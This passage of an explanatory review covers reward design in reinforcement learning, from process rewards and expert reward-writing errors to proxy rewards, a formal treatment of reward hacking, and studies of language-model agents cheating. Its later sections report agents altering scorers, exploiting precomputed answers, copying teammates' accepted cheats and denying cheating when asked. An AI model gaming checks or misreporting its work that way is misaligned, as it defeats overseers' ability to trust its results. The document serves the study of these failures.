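| trained away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unaltered model hardly learned without the process reward and nearly always succeeded with it. The process reward made almost no difference for the model that already produced the right answer a quarter of the time. With the process reward, the average reward of the model in the bottom row rose to about 0.6, so it was learning the intermediate steps, but it never reached the answer. The experiment is unusually favourable to process rewards, because the researchers knew the solution and wrote the milestones for one problem.

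A cruder dense reward had mixed results. Clay and colleagues trained models to produce a line from a film, and in some runs rewarded an output more the fewer edits it needed to match the line. One small model's success rate rose from about 0.5% to 10% with the all-or-nothing reward and to nearly 50% with the edit-based one. But when the model had first practised the line, the edit-based reward did worse than the all-or-nothing one. The researchers think this was probably because it gave too little incentive to get the line exactly right.

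The other difficulty is the computation a reward requires, which comparisons often leave out. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) carried out 1,668 training runs on six small models. GRPO is a common training method that samples several solutions to each problem and gives every word of a solution the same credit, based on how the solution did relative to the others. The researchers compared it with a reward that divides each solution into six segments. At each of the five cuts, the model writes four continuations, and the share that end correctly estimates the chance of success from there. If the estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.75 over a segment, the segment earns 0.5. The reward is therefore a difference of potentials, with the chance of success as the potential.

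The table shows the result for one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics.

| Basis of comparison | Segment reward minus outcome reward, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| same number of updates | +1.5 |
| same training time | −7.8 |
| same amount of generated text | −14.3 |

Each update with the segment reward was slightly more useful, but the continuations took up 91% of all the text the model generated. For the same amount of text, training made 584 updates with the outcome reward alone and 50 with the segment reward. Writing one continuation at each cut instead of four reduced the segment reward's deficit to 6.8 points with equal text and 2.2 points with equal training time. In a separate test, four versions of the dense reward were each given as much training time as the outcome reward, and none beat it.

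The two studies are compatible. Clay and colleagues' model almost never solved its problem, so an outcome reward gave it little to learn from. Their study also didn't account for the resources needed to judge the steps. Singh, Chen and colleagues trained models on many problems that the models could already solve some of the time. Feedback on each step seems worthwhile when success is very rare, and much less so when the model often succeeds on its own.

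Singh, Chen and colleagues also tried keeping the reward fixed and choosing which problems to train on. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem if its sampled solutions are all right or all wrong, so they selected problems that the model was predicted to solve about half the time. For the same amount of generated text, this raised accuracy by 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.7 on another small model, but the other four models showed no significant gain on the same set of problems. The method mostly helped when the available problems were too hard for the model on average, so that choosing ones it could solve about half the time meant choosing easier ones. Even then, it mainly gave the model a head start, and doubling the initial learning rate of ordinary training came within half a point of the same result.

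## How people write reward functions, and the errors they make

Most designers write a reward function by hand, train an agent with it, and change it if the agent fails to learn, learns too slowly or learns the wrong thing. Few can test 54,000 reward functions, as Singh and colleagues did for their box-opening agent. Sutton and Barto acknowledge in their textbook that reward design is often an informal process of trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

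A change meant to speed up learning can also change the task, as the bonus for steps towards the charger did.

### Thirty experts and a simple task

Booth and colleagues watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, 17 of them PhD students, design a reward for a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, with walls in between. At each step the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. Each run lasts 200 steps, and the score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

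The participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise specifies the task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Yet 97% of the participants added hints, such as a reward for not being thirsty. They had some reason to, because the makers of the ten best agents won a bonus and agents were scored on their performance throughout training, which favours fast learners.

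Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward, so slow learning can't explain the failures. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The corners changed at random each time a participant trained an agent, so someone who got only easy layouts might never have seen the fault.

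One participant's reward shows what went wrong.

| State | Exact reward | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| neither | 1 | 1 |

The participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and quenching thirst matters more than eating. This ranks individual moments sensibly, but the agent maximises the sum of rewards over time. If it stays at the water and drinks, it is hungry but not thirsty on about ten steps in eleven, and earns just under 0.2 per step. If it sets off for distant food and becomes thirsty on the way, it loses 1 for every step back to the water. The policy that earns the most reward is therefore to drink forever, which scores zero on the actual task.

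Of the 30 experts, 83% talked about ranking states in this way, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate or that some states come up more often than others. Booth and colleagues consider this focus on ranking states the main cause of the invalid rewards. A designer can avoid the mistake by adding up the rewards for a few likely behaviours, including doing nothing useful, before training.

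### When a reward suits only one learner

A reward can state the task correctly and still work with only one learning algorithm. Let $M(r, D)$ be the average true score of agents trained on reward $r$ with a set $D$ of algorithms and settings. Booth and colleagues call a reward $r_1$ *overfitted* to a narrow set $D_1$ if there is another reward $r_2$ for which

$$M(r_1, D_1) > M(r_2, D_1) \quad\text{but}\quad M(r_1, D) < M(r_2, D),$$

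where $D$ is the wider range of algorithms and settings. Trial and error tends to produce such rewards, because the designer keeps whichever reward does best with the algorithm at hand.

Booth and colleagues tested how much the choice of algorithm matters by training Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. One of these gave −1 in every state except the best, which gave 0.1. Over 2,000 runs, agents with a discount factor of 0.8 spent about 94,000 steps free of hunger on average, and agents with a discount factor of 0.99 only about 13,000. A likely reason is that endless hunger has a value of $-1/(1-0.8) = -5$ with a discount factor of 0.8 and −100 with 0.99, so initial estimates near zero are far more optimistic with 0.99 and take longer to correct.

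The ranking of the rewards changed almost completely when the discount factor or the algorithm changed. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the rankings for different discount factors had correlations of 0.04 to 0.12. Across four algorithms, the rankings of 107 expert-written rewards had correlations of −0.08 to 0.25. Some of this variation is probably noise, since each score was an average over only ten agents. But the largest differences held up when Booth and colleagues repeated the training. In 30 further trials, one handwritten reward averaged about 139,000 with one algorithm and 15,000 with another.

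The experts' choices followed the same pattern. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant replaced a reward that scored 138,092 with one that scored 1,031. Counting all 15 cases as overfitting is generous, because the discarded reward had to do much better with only one algorithm, which needn't have been the one the participant used.

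Overfitting also distorts research. If a team tunes a reward with its own algorithm and then uses that reward to compare the algorithm with a rival, the rival is at a disadvantage. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to define the task and judge the results, and another that the designer may tune freely as a setting of the learning algorithm.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

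Published rewards for harder tasks have similar faults. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals. They studied ten in detail, with help from the papers' authors, and developed eight checks that require no additional training runs. A reward that fails any of the first four checks is faulty, and one that fails any of the others may be.

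| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The reward includes hints about how to drive | 13 of 19 papers, and arguably 2 more |
| It ranks a crash above staying parked | 7 of 9 |
| It tolerates more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 |
| The trained car exploits a loophole | one mild case |
| The reward omits an outcome that matters | no count |
| It counts the same outcome twice | no count |
| The designers tuned it by trial and error | 8 of 8 who described their process |
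| The paper leaves out part of the task's definition | 9 of 10 |

The hints included rewards for staying in the centre of the lane, steering straight and overtaking, and penalties for changing lanes. Following each hint usually goes with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes gives a car a reason to stay beside a swerving driver. Knox and colleagues studied eight papers with hints in detail, and none separated the hints from the true reward or mentioned a guarantee like the one for potential-based shaping. The loophole came from a racing game, where the reward favoured the middle of the track, so the car stayed there even when a faster line was available.

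For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. The reward function in the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave 1 for every metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 for total collision damage. That penalty cancelled out a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. On a one-kilometre trip, a car would get about 1,003 for arriving, 501 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked.

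### How many crashes a reward accepts

Two of the nine rewards did rank the parked car above the crash. For these two, Knox and colleagues asked how high the risk of a crash would have to be before the reward favoured staying parked, which is the break-even point from the continuity axiom.

One of the two was a reward function for crossing an intersection, which Isele and colleagues published in 2018. The car gets 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a crash and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes four seconds and that a car that never moves runs out of time after twenty.

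| Outcome | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| crosses safely | $1 - 20 \times 0.01$ | 0.8 |
| crashes halfway | $-10 - 10 \times 0.01$ | −10.1 |
| never moves | $-100 \times 0.01$ | −1 |

If $q$ is the probability of a crash, driving and waiting are equally good when

$$0.8\,(1-q) - 10.1\,q = -1,$$

which gives $q = 1.8/10.9$, or about 0.165. The reward favours driving even if the car crashes on almost one crossing in six. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so this amounts to one crash for every 110 metres of driving.

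The strictest of the nine rewards had its break-even point at about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, who would crash about once in 2,000 kilometres. They also take drunkenness to multiply the risk by 37, so sober drivers of that age would crash about once in 75,000 kilometres. The comparison is rough, because the figures for people include only crashes reported to the police, an intersection is more dangerous than an average stretch of road, and one of the nine rewards was for the racing game, where crashes hurt nobody. But these differences don't come close to explaining why the break-even crash rate for the intersection reward is several hundred thousand times the crash rate of sober teenagers.

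The designer would have to raise the crash penalty from 10 to nearly 7 million to put the break-even point at the sober teenager's crash rate. Knox and colleagues accept that an agent can learn never to move under such a large penalty, because beginners crash often, but they think leniency for beginners belongs in a separate shaping reward. How bad a crash is doesn't depend on how well the agent currently drives, but the designer could start training with a small penalty and raise it to its true level as the agent improves.

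Finding the true level is harder. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, which would remove the need for arbitrary weights. Some outcomes already have official figures. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at \$11.6 million, so removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth \$11.60. Designers can use this figure to answer one of the questions about odds that few of them could answer on their own.

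Other outcomes are hard to measure in any unit. Suppose the reward for progress is the fraction of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway then earns the same average reward as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that work on autonomous driving paid too little attention to reward design.

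### Stating a goal instead

People might make fewer mistakes if they could name the end state they want instead of writing a reward function. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compared the two methods with members of the public, most of whom had never taken a course in AI. Participants watched a video of a robot moving a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks or a car collecting a passenger, then specified the behaviour they had seen. They stated goals by ticking the facts that should be true at the end, and rewards by filling in a table of scores, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

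| Version of the study | Answers of each kind | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| main study | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| videos also highlight facts that become false | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| scores for facts only, not for actions | 15 | 67% | 67% |

Most wrong goals in the main study included a fact that was true during the task but not at the end. For example, participants ticked "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot had put it down by the end. They were describing the steps of the task, which a reward can credit but a final state can't. When the videos showed more clearly which facts had stopped being true, the difference between the two methods nearly disappeared.

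The scoring slightly favoured rewards, because a reward counted as correct even if other behaviour was equally good under it, as happened with 9% of the rewards in the main study. Without these, 38% were correct, still about twice the figure for goals. Participants nevertheless preferred goals. In the main study, 87% found goals easier to specify, and rewards took about 80% longer. A second group had to choose which of three videos showed the behaviour that a given goal or reward would produce, and more than 90% of their answers were right for both goals and rewards.

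Each task had only six or seven facts and four or five actions, and nothing was left to chance. The robots also couldn't get stuck in a loop, so the experiment excluded the error that many of Booth and colleagues' experts made. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that goals are always easier to state correctly, but it is weak evidence that the public could write rewards for a real robot.

### Measuring agreement with a person's rankings

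The crash check compares a reward with a person's judgement on one or two cases. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this kind of comparison into a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks several courses of events, or gambles between them, and the reward ranks the same ones by expected return. If $P$ pairs are in the same order in both rankings and $Q$ pairs are in opposite orders, the score is

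$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}},$$

where $X_0$ counts the pairs that only the reward ties and $Y_0$ those that only the person ties. A score of 1 means full agreement and −1 means that every pair is reversed. The designer doesn't need to know the true reward function to compute it.

In their example, a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A 90% chance of a safe drive with a 10% chance of a crash averages 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, though most people would not. These four options form six pairs, and the reward orders five of them as most people would, so the score is $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67. The coefficient counts all disagreements equally, so it would also be 0.67 if the only disagreement were over something trivial. A designer needs to check which pairs are in the wrong order as well as the score.

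Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The practitioners picked the reward that produced better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient's score for each. The expert ranking used to compute the scores came from the true measure of performance, which a designer normally doesn't have, and the comparison doesn't include the time a real expert would need to produce the ranking.

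*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, harder test, in which another 11 practitioners set eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see which of two landings an expert preferred and what return their reward gave to each, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The 20% average has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is only possible if one person's reward worked almost perfectly and the other four hardly worked at all. With groups this small, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Participants also still had to change the weights many times, on average 44 with the coefficient and 50 without it.

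Muslimani and colleagues therefore also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. For two courses of events with returns $G_1$ and $G_2$, the loss is

$$1 - y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if the person prefers the second, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the loss responds to a gap. This loss never exceeds 2. The usual loss, based on Bradley and Terry's formula, grows without limit as the model disagrees more strongly with a label, and is about 10 when the gap is 10 in the wrong direction. A few mistaken labels can therefore pull the model further off course. On three simulated control tasks, reward models trained with the new loss matched or beat those trained with the usual one, and in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 they led to more distinct driving styles.

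### Letting a language model do the tuning

Designers can also automate the trial and error. In Eureka, a system that Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues presented in 2023, the language model GPT-4 reads the code of a simulated environment and writes several reward functions. The system trains an agent with each one, then prompts GPT-4 with the results to write better versions. Its reward functions outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

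Like Singh and colleagues' search, Eureka needs a separate measure of success, so somebody still has to state the task. Automation also doesn't prevent overfitting, because the system keeps the rewards that work best with the algorithm it uses. Each round takes a full training run, which Muslimani and colleagues say is why they couldn't include such tools in their interactive study.

### Rewards that adapt to the user

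A more ambitious idea is to let the reward keep changing while the agent is in use. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, so they will need rewards that don't depend on people judging every action. They propose building these rewards from *grounded signals*, which are quantities measured in the world, such as costs, exam results or energy use. A neural network would choose and combine the signals to suit the user's request. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken.

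The network would also learn from the user, adjusting how it combined the signals if the user reported being dissatisfied. There are two levels of optimisation, with the agent maximising the current reward and the system revising that reward to improve the user's feedback. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of feedback could guide a great deal of independent learning.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of reinforcement learning agents, argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the plan would fail with very capable agents. Using Silver and Sutton's own examples, he says an agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker or forcing the user to exercise. If the reward included the user's satisfaction, the agent could get more reward by pressuring the user to report being satisfied. Byrnes sees little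 use in being able to choose flexibly between reward functions if all of them are dangerous.

Silver had defended the idea in a podcast, using the thought experiment of a machine that covers the world in paperclips because somebody asked it to make as many as possible. He said a system that responded to human distress would change its reward as soon as the paperclips began to upset people. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, where Byrnes answered him.

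Silver's argument is reasonable for mistakes that users notice early and can undo. Someone whose fitness programme ruins their sleep can complain the next morning, and the system can give more weight to sleep. In effect, trial and error continues after training, with the user taking over the designer's role. Byrnes agrees that training an agent, looking at what it does and correcting the reward works well today. He expects this to fail once agents can plan around the correction, for instance by behaving well until nobody can switch them off.

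In replies to readers on the Alignment Forum, Byrnes said he expected ordinary debugging to keep working for the kind of language models then in use. He said he was worried about future systems that learn nearly all their behaviour through reinforcement learning. He thinks a reward function that would make such a system both capable and kind probably exists, but that nobody yet knows how to write it.

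## Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Until somebody can write the reward function Byrnes has in mind, designers have to train agents on approximations. A *proxy reward* is the reward used in training in place of the *true objective*, which is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. *Reward hacking* means scoring higher on the proxy while doing worse on the true objective. A proxy can work well for a long time and then fail when an agent becomes good enough at maximising it.

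### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Take an environment and a set of policies, and let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the expected returns under two reward functions. The two functions are *hackable* if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

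A proxy and a true objective form an *unhackable* pair on a set of policies if no switch from one policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ in the set raises the proxy and lowers the true objective. An unhackable proxy may rank two policies as equal when the true objective doesn't, but it never ranks them in the opposite order.

The designer of the can-collecting robot forgot to penalise rescues. The written reward and the true objective are therefore a hackable pair, because switching from the cautious policy to the bold one raises the written reward but lowers the true objective.

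Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and gets a separate reward for each. The designer simplifies the true reward by either leaving out a room or treating all rooms alike. We assume for now that the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Hackable? | A pair in the wrong order |
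|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no | none |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes | attic alone beats bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no | none |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | attic and bedroom beat kitchen alone |

The last two rows have the same proxy and nearly the same true rewards. The proxy is safe when the kitchen is worth 2, because any two rooms are then worth more than any one. It is unsafe when the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together. A designer who knows only that the kitchen matters most can't tell which row applies.

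### Why almost no proxy is completely safe

The proxy in the first row is safe only because the robot must clean a given room either every day or never. Suppose it could clean a room on some days and not others. Cleaning only the kitchen, every day, scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true objective. Cleaning the attic on half of all days, chosen at random, scores 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy score and lowers the true one, so the proxy and true objective are now a hackable pair.

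Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy reward can be hacked unless it ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. A proxy that gives every policy the same value is useless, and one that ranks policies exactly as the true reward does is as hard to find as the true reward.

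The proof is short if the agent may choose randomly between two policies at the start and then follow the chosen one throughout. If a pair is unhackable, some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. Let the agent follow the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the value of this mixture rises steadily from the lowest possible value to the highest under either reward. Any other policy $\pi$ therefore has the same value as one mixture under the proxy, at $\lambda = \alpha$, and as one under the true objective, at $\lambda = \beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the mixture with $\lambda$ halfway between them is better than $\pi$ under one reward and worse under the other, which makes the pair hackable. So $\alpha$ must equal $\beta$ for every policy, and both rewards rank all policies by that number.

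In the cleaning example, the best policy cleans the whole house, for a proxy score of 2 and a true score of 3, and the worst cleans nothing. Cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy score of 0, so $\alpha = 0$, and a true score of 1, so $\beta = 1/3$. The halfway mixture cleans the whole house with probability 1/6 and otherwise nothing. Compared with cleaning only the kitchen, it has a higher proxy score (1/3 instead of 0) but a lower true score (1/2 instead of 1).

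The full theorem also covers agents that choose each action from the current state alone. As in Skalse and Abate's proof about several objectives, a policy's value is linear in how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function defines a direction of steepest improvement in these frequencies. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises value under one and lowers it under the other. Any set of policies that includes a policy and all slight variations of it allows such a change.

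That condition makes it hard to avoid the theorem by restricting the policies. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies if a designer considers only nearly deterministic policies, or only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, as a good learner's policy should be. Both sets contain enough slight variations to meet the condition.

For a finite set of policies, however, they proved that some unhackable proxy is always neither useless nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on one line. If the robot can only clean the attic never, on half of all days or every day, any reward must rank the three policies in that order, in the reverse order or as equal, so no proxy can rank two of them as equal and the third differently.

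Even with a finite set of policies, safe simplifications of a reward can be scarce. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. For each ranking of the policies that some reward could produce, they could make only one of the six pairs equal without making all four equal. Most modern agents don't choose from a short list of policies. A language model, for instance, picks each word at random according to probabilities that training adjusts in small steps.

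Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. It counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if the only policies they rank in opposite order are ones that no agent would ever find. A dishwashing robot could in theory neglect the dishes and solve climate change, which would lower its proxy reward and greatly benefit its owners, but it is very unlikely to discover how to do that by accident. So hackability means that hacking is possible, not that it will occur. The theorem does undermine the common hope that a reward for a narrow task can be safe without covering anything else people care about. If the true objective includes those other things, the narrow reward is a hackable proxy for it.

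### Early cases

The best-known example comes from a boat-racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

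DeepMind (2020) explains the result as a failure of reward shaping. The points for targets were meant to guide players along the course, but they weren't based on a potential, so they changed which policy was best, just as the bonus for steps towards the charger did. The same score causes less trouble with human players, probably because they already want to win the race.

Skalse and colleagues list several other cases. An evolutionary algorithm meant to design an oscillator produced a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. A robot meant to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, which fooled the learned reward model. Some universities rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings. The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart.

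Alexander Pan and colleagues studied the problem systematically in 2022. Skalse and colleagues report that Pan's team wrote proxy rewards by hand for several environments, trained agents on them, and found hacking in 5 of 9 settings. In some cases, the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Borja Ibarz and colleagues had published similar curves in 2018 for reward models learned from people's judgements of Atari games. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) credits Leo Gao and colleagues with showing in 2023 that optimising hard against a learned reward model ends in reward hacking.

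This can happen even with a very accurate reward model. Suppose the quality of a chatbot's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 9, and the reward model scores 999 answers in 1,000 exactly right. The remaining answer is worthless, but the reward model gives it a 10. A developer samples answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Answers sampled | Average score of the answer kept | Its average true quality |
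|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The reward model is an excellent guide when the developer draws ten samples, but with 10,000 the developer almost always gets a worthless answer. Only the number of samples differs between rows. The reward model would be 99.9% accurate on randomly chosen answers, but the search picks out the cases where it is wrong. A more capable agent searches better, so it can do worse on the true objective than a weaker agent with the same proxy.

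Leaving something out of the reward can do damage even without such rare errors. In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that optimising a proxy that includes only some of the features that matter can make the true reward arbitrarily low. Their result holds if each extra unit of a feature is worth less than the one before and requires giving up more of the other features. The agent keeps sacrificing the features the proxy omits for ever smaller gains in the ones it includes.

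### Rewards for language models

Developers now train language models with several kinds of proxy. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check an answer against a known solution or a set of tests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this makes outcomes simple to verify but doesn't settle what else to reward, such as style, consistency or length. Where nobody can write an automatic check, as with medical advice, developers use *rubrics*, which divide quality into explicit criteria. A second language model judges the answer on each one, and a formula combines the judgements into a single number. The reward depends heavily on how good the judge is.

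*Rubric Dropout* reports that models also hack rubric-based rewards. Specific, verifiable criteria are hard to write for every prompt in a large dataset, so generic ones end up in the rubrics. The paper measures hacking as the gap between the training reward and a measure of quality that doesn't use the training judge or rubrics. This gap opens late in training. The paper proposes hiding a different random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the model has no fixed target to exploit.

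Another remedy is to combine a judge with an automatic check. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. The judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and multiplying the mean by 5 gives a score between 5 and 25. For some of the data, a program also checks the prediction and scores it 0 or 25. The developers combine the judge's and program's scores at a ratio of 9 to 1 and report that the program's checks reduce hacking.

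If that ratio is a weighting of the two scores, the check offers limited protection. A wrong prediction that earns full marks from the judge scores $0.9 \times 25 = 22.5$, while a correct one that the judge rates 3 out of 5 on every criterion scores $0.9 \times 15 + 0.1 \times 25 = 16$. The check slightly reduces the advantage of fooling the judge, but fooling it can still earn a higher score than predicting correctly.

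### How often current models cheat

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of advanced AI systems, gave detailed evidence from models in use. It found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large collection of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated in every run. The model looked up answers that the scoring program had already computed, interfered with speed measurements, and altered the scorer to accept anything. METR suggests that cheating was more common on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function there, though the tasks were also harder.

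These runs were tests rather than training, so o3 received no reward for its score. According to METR, o3 probably acquired the habit of cheating during training, in environments that resembled the tests. Unlike the boat-racing agent, which had no concept of a race, o3 could describe what its users wanted. After o3 had planned one of these cheats, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

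METR's counts are probably too low. It looked for cheating in runs by an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by inspecting unusually high scores and by having a language model read the transcripts. It found five cases in total, but only two turned up under both methods. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tries to avoid this uncertainty by planting loopholes in tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This gives reliable counts for the planted loopholes, though an agent may find others.

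Newer tests show large differences between models. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, with results for 20 models on 25 scenarios. The table combines some of the tracker's figures with others from a Ukrainian news report on the same test, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

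| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, so its cheating rates can't be compared directly with METR's. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the definition includes tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

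A low rate of cheating on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026, all five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In METR's tests a year earlier, o3 had generally described its cheating in its output. To study the problem under controlled conditions, Çağatan and Zhao (2026, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*) converted classic reinforcement learning safety tasks into text.

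### Cheating that spreads between agents

The rate of reward hacking for a single agent can also be a poor guide to what happens in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests was faulty and rejected every correct solution. The agent could submit correct code and fail, report the faulty test, or break an explicit rule by writing code just to pass that test.

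Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. A further experiment traced most of the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which didn't permit cheating but revealed the proxy by saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it.

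Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. The effect varied between models.

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| one | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid mentions another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the models' ranking may depend on the setting.

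Vaid considers whether the accepted cheat acts as permission or simply shows the agents a method that works. The evidence supports both explanations. Agents copied the same cheat more often when the record marked it as accepted than as rejected, which suggests permission. Yet most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected, which permission can't explain.

In a larger experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, agents received a second problem in the same conversation, and 70% of those that had met an accepted cheat on the first problem broke the rule again. When a fresh agent took over with only the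 first agent's notes, 39% broke the rule, close to the 32% among agents that had never seen a cheat.

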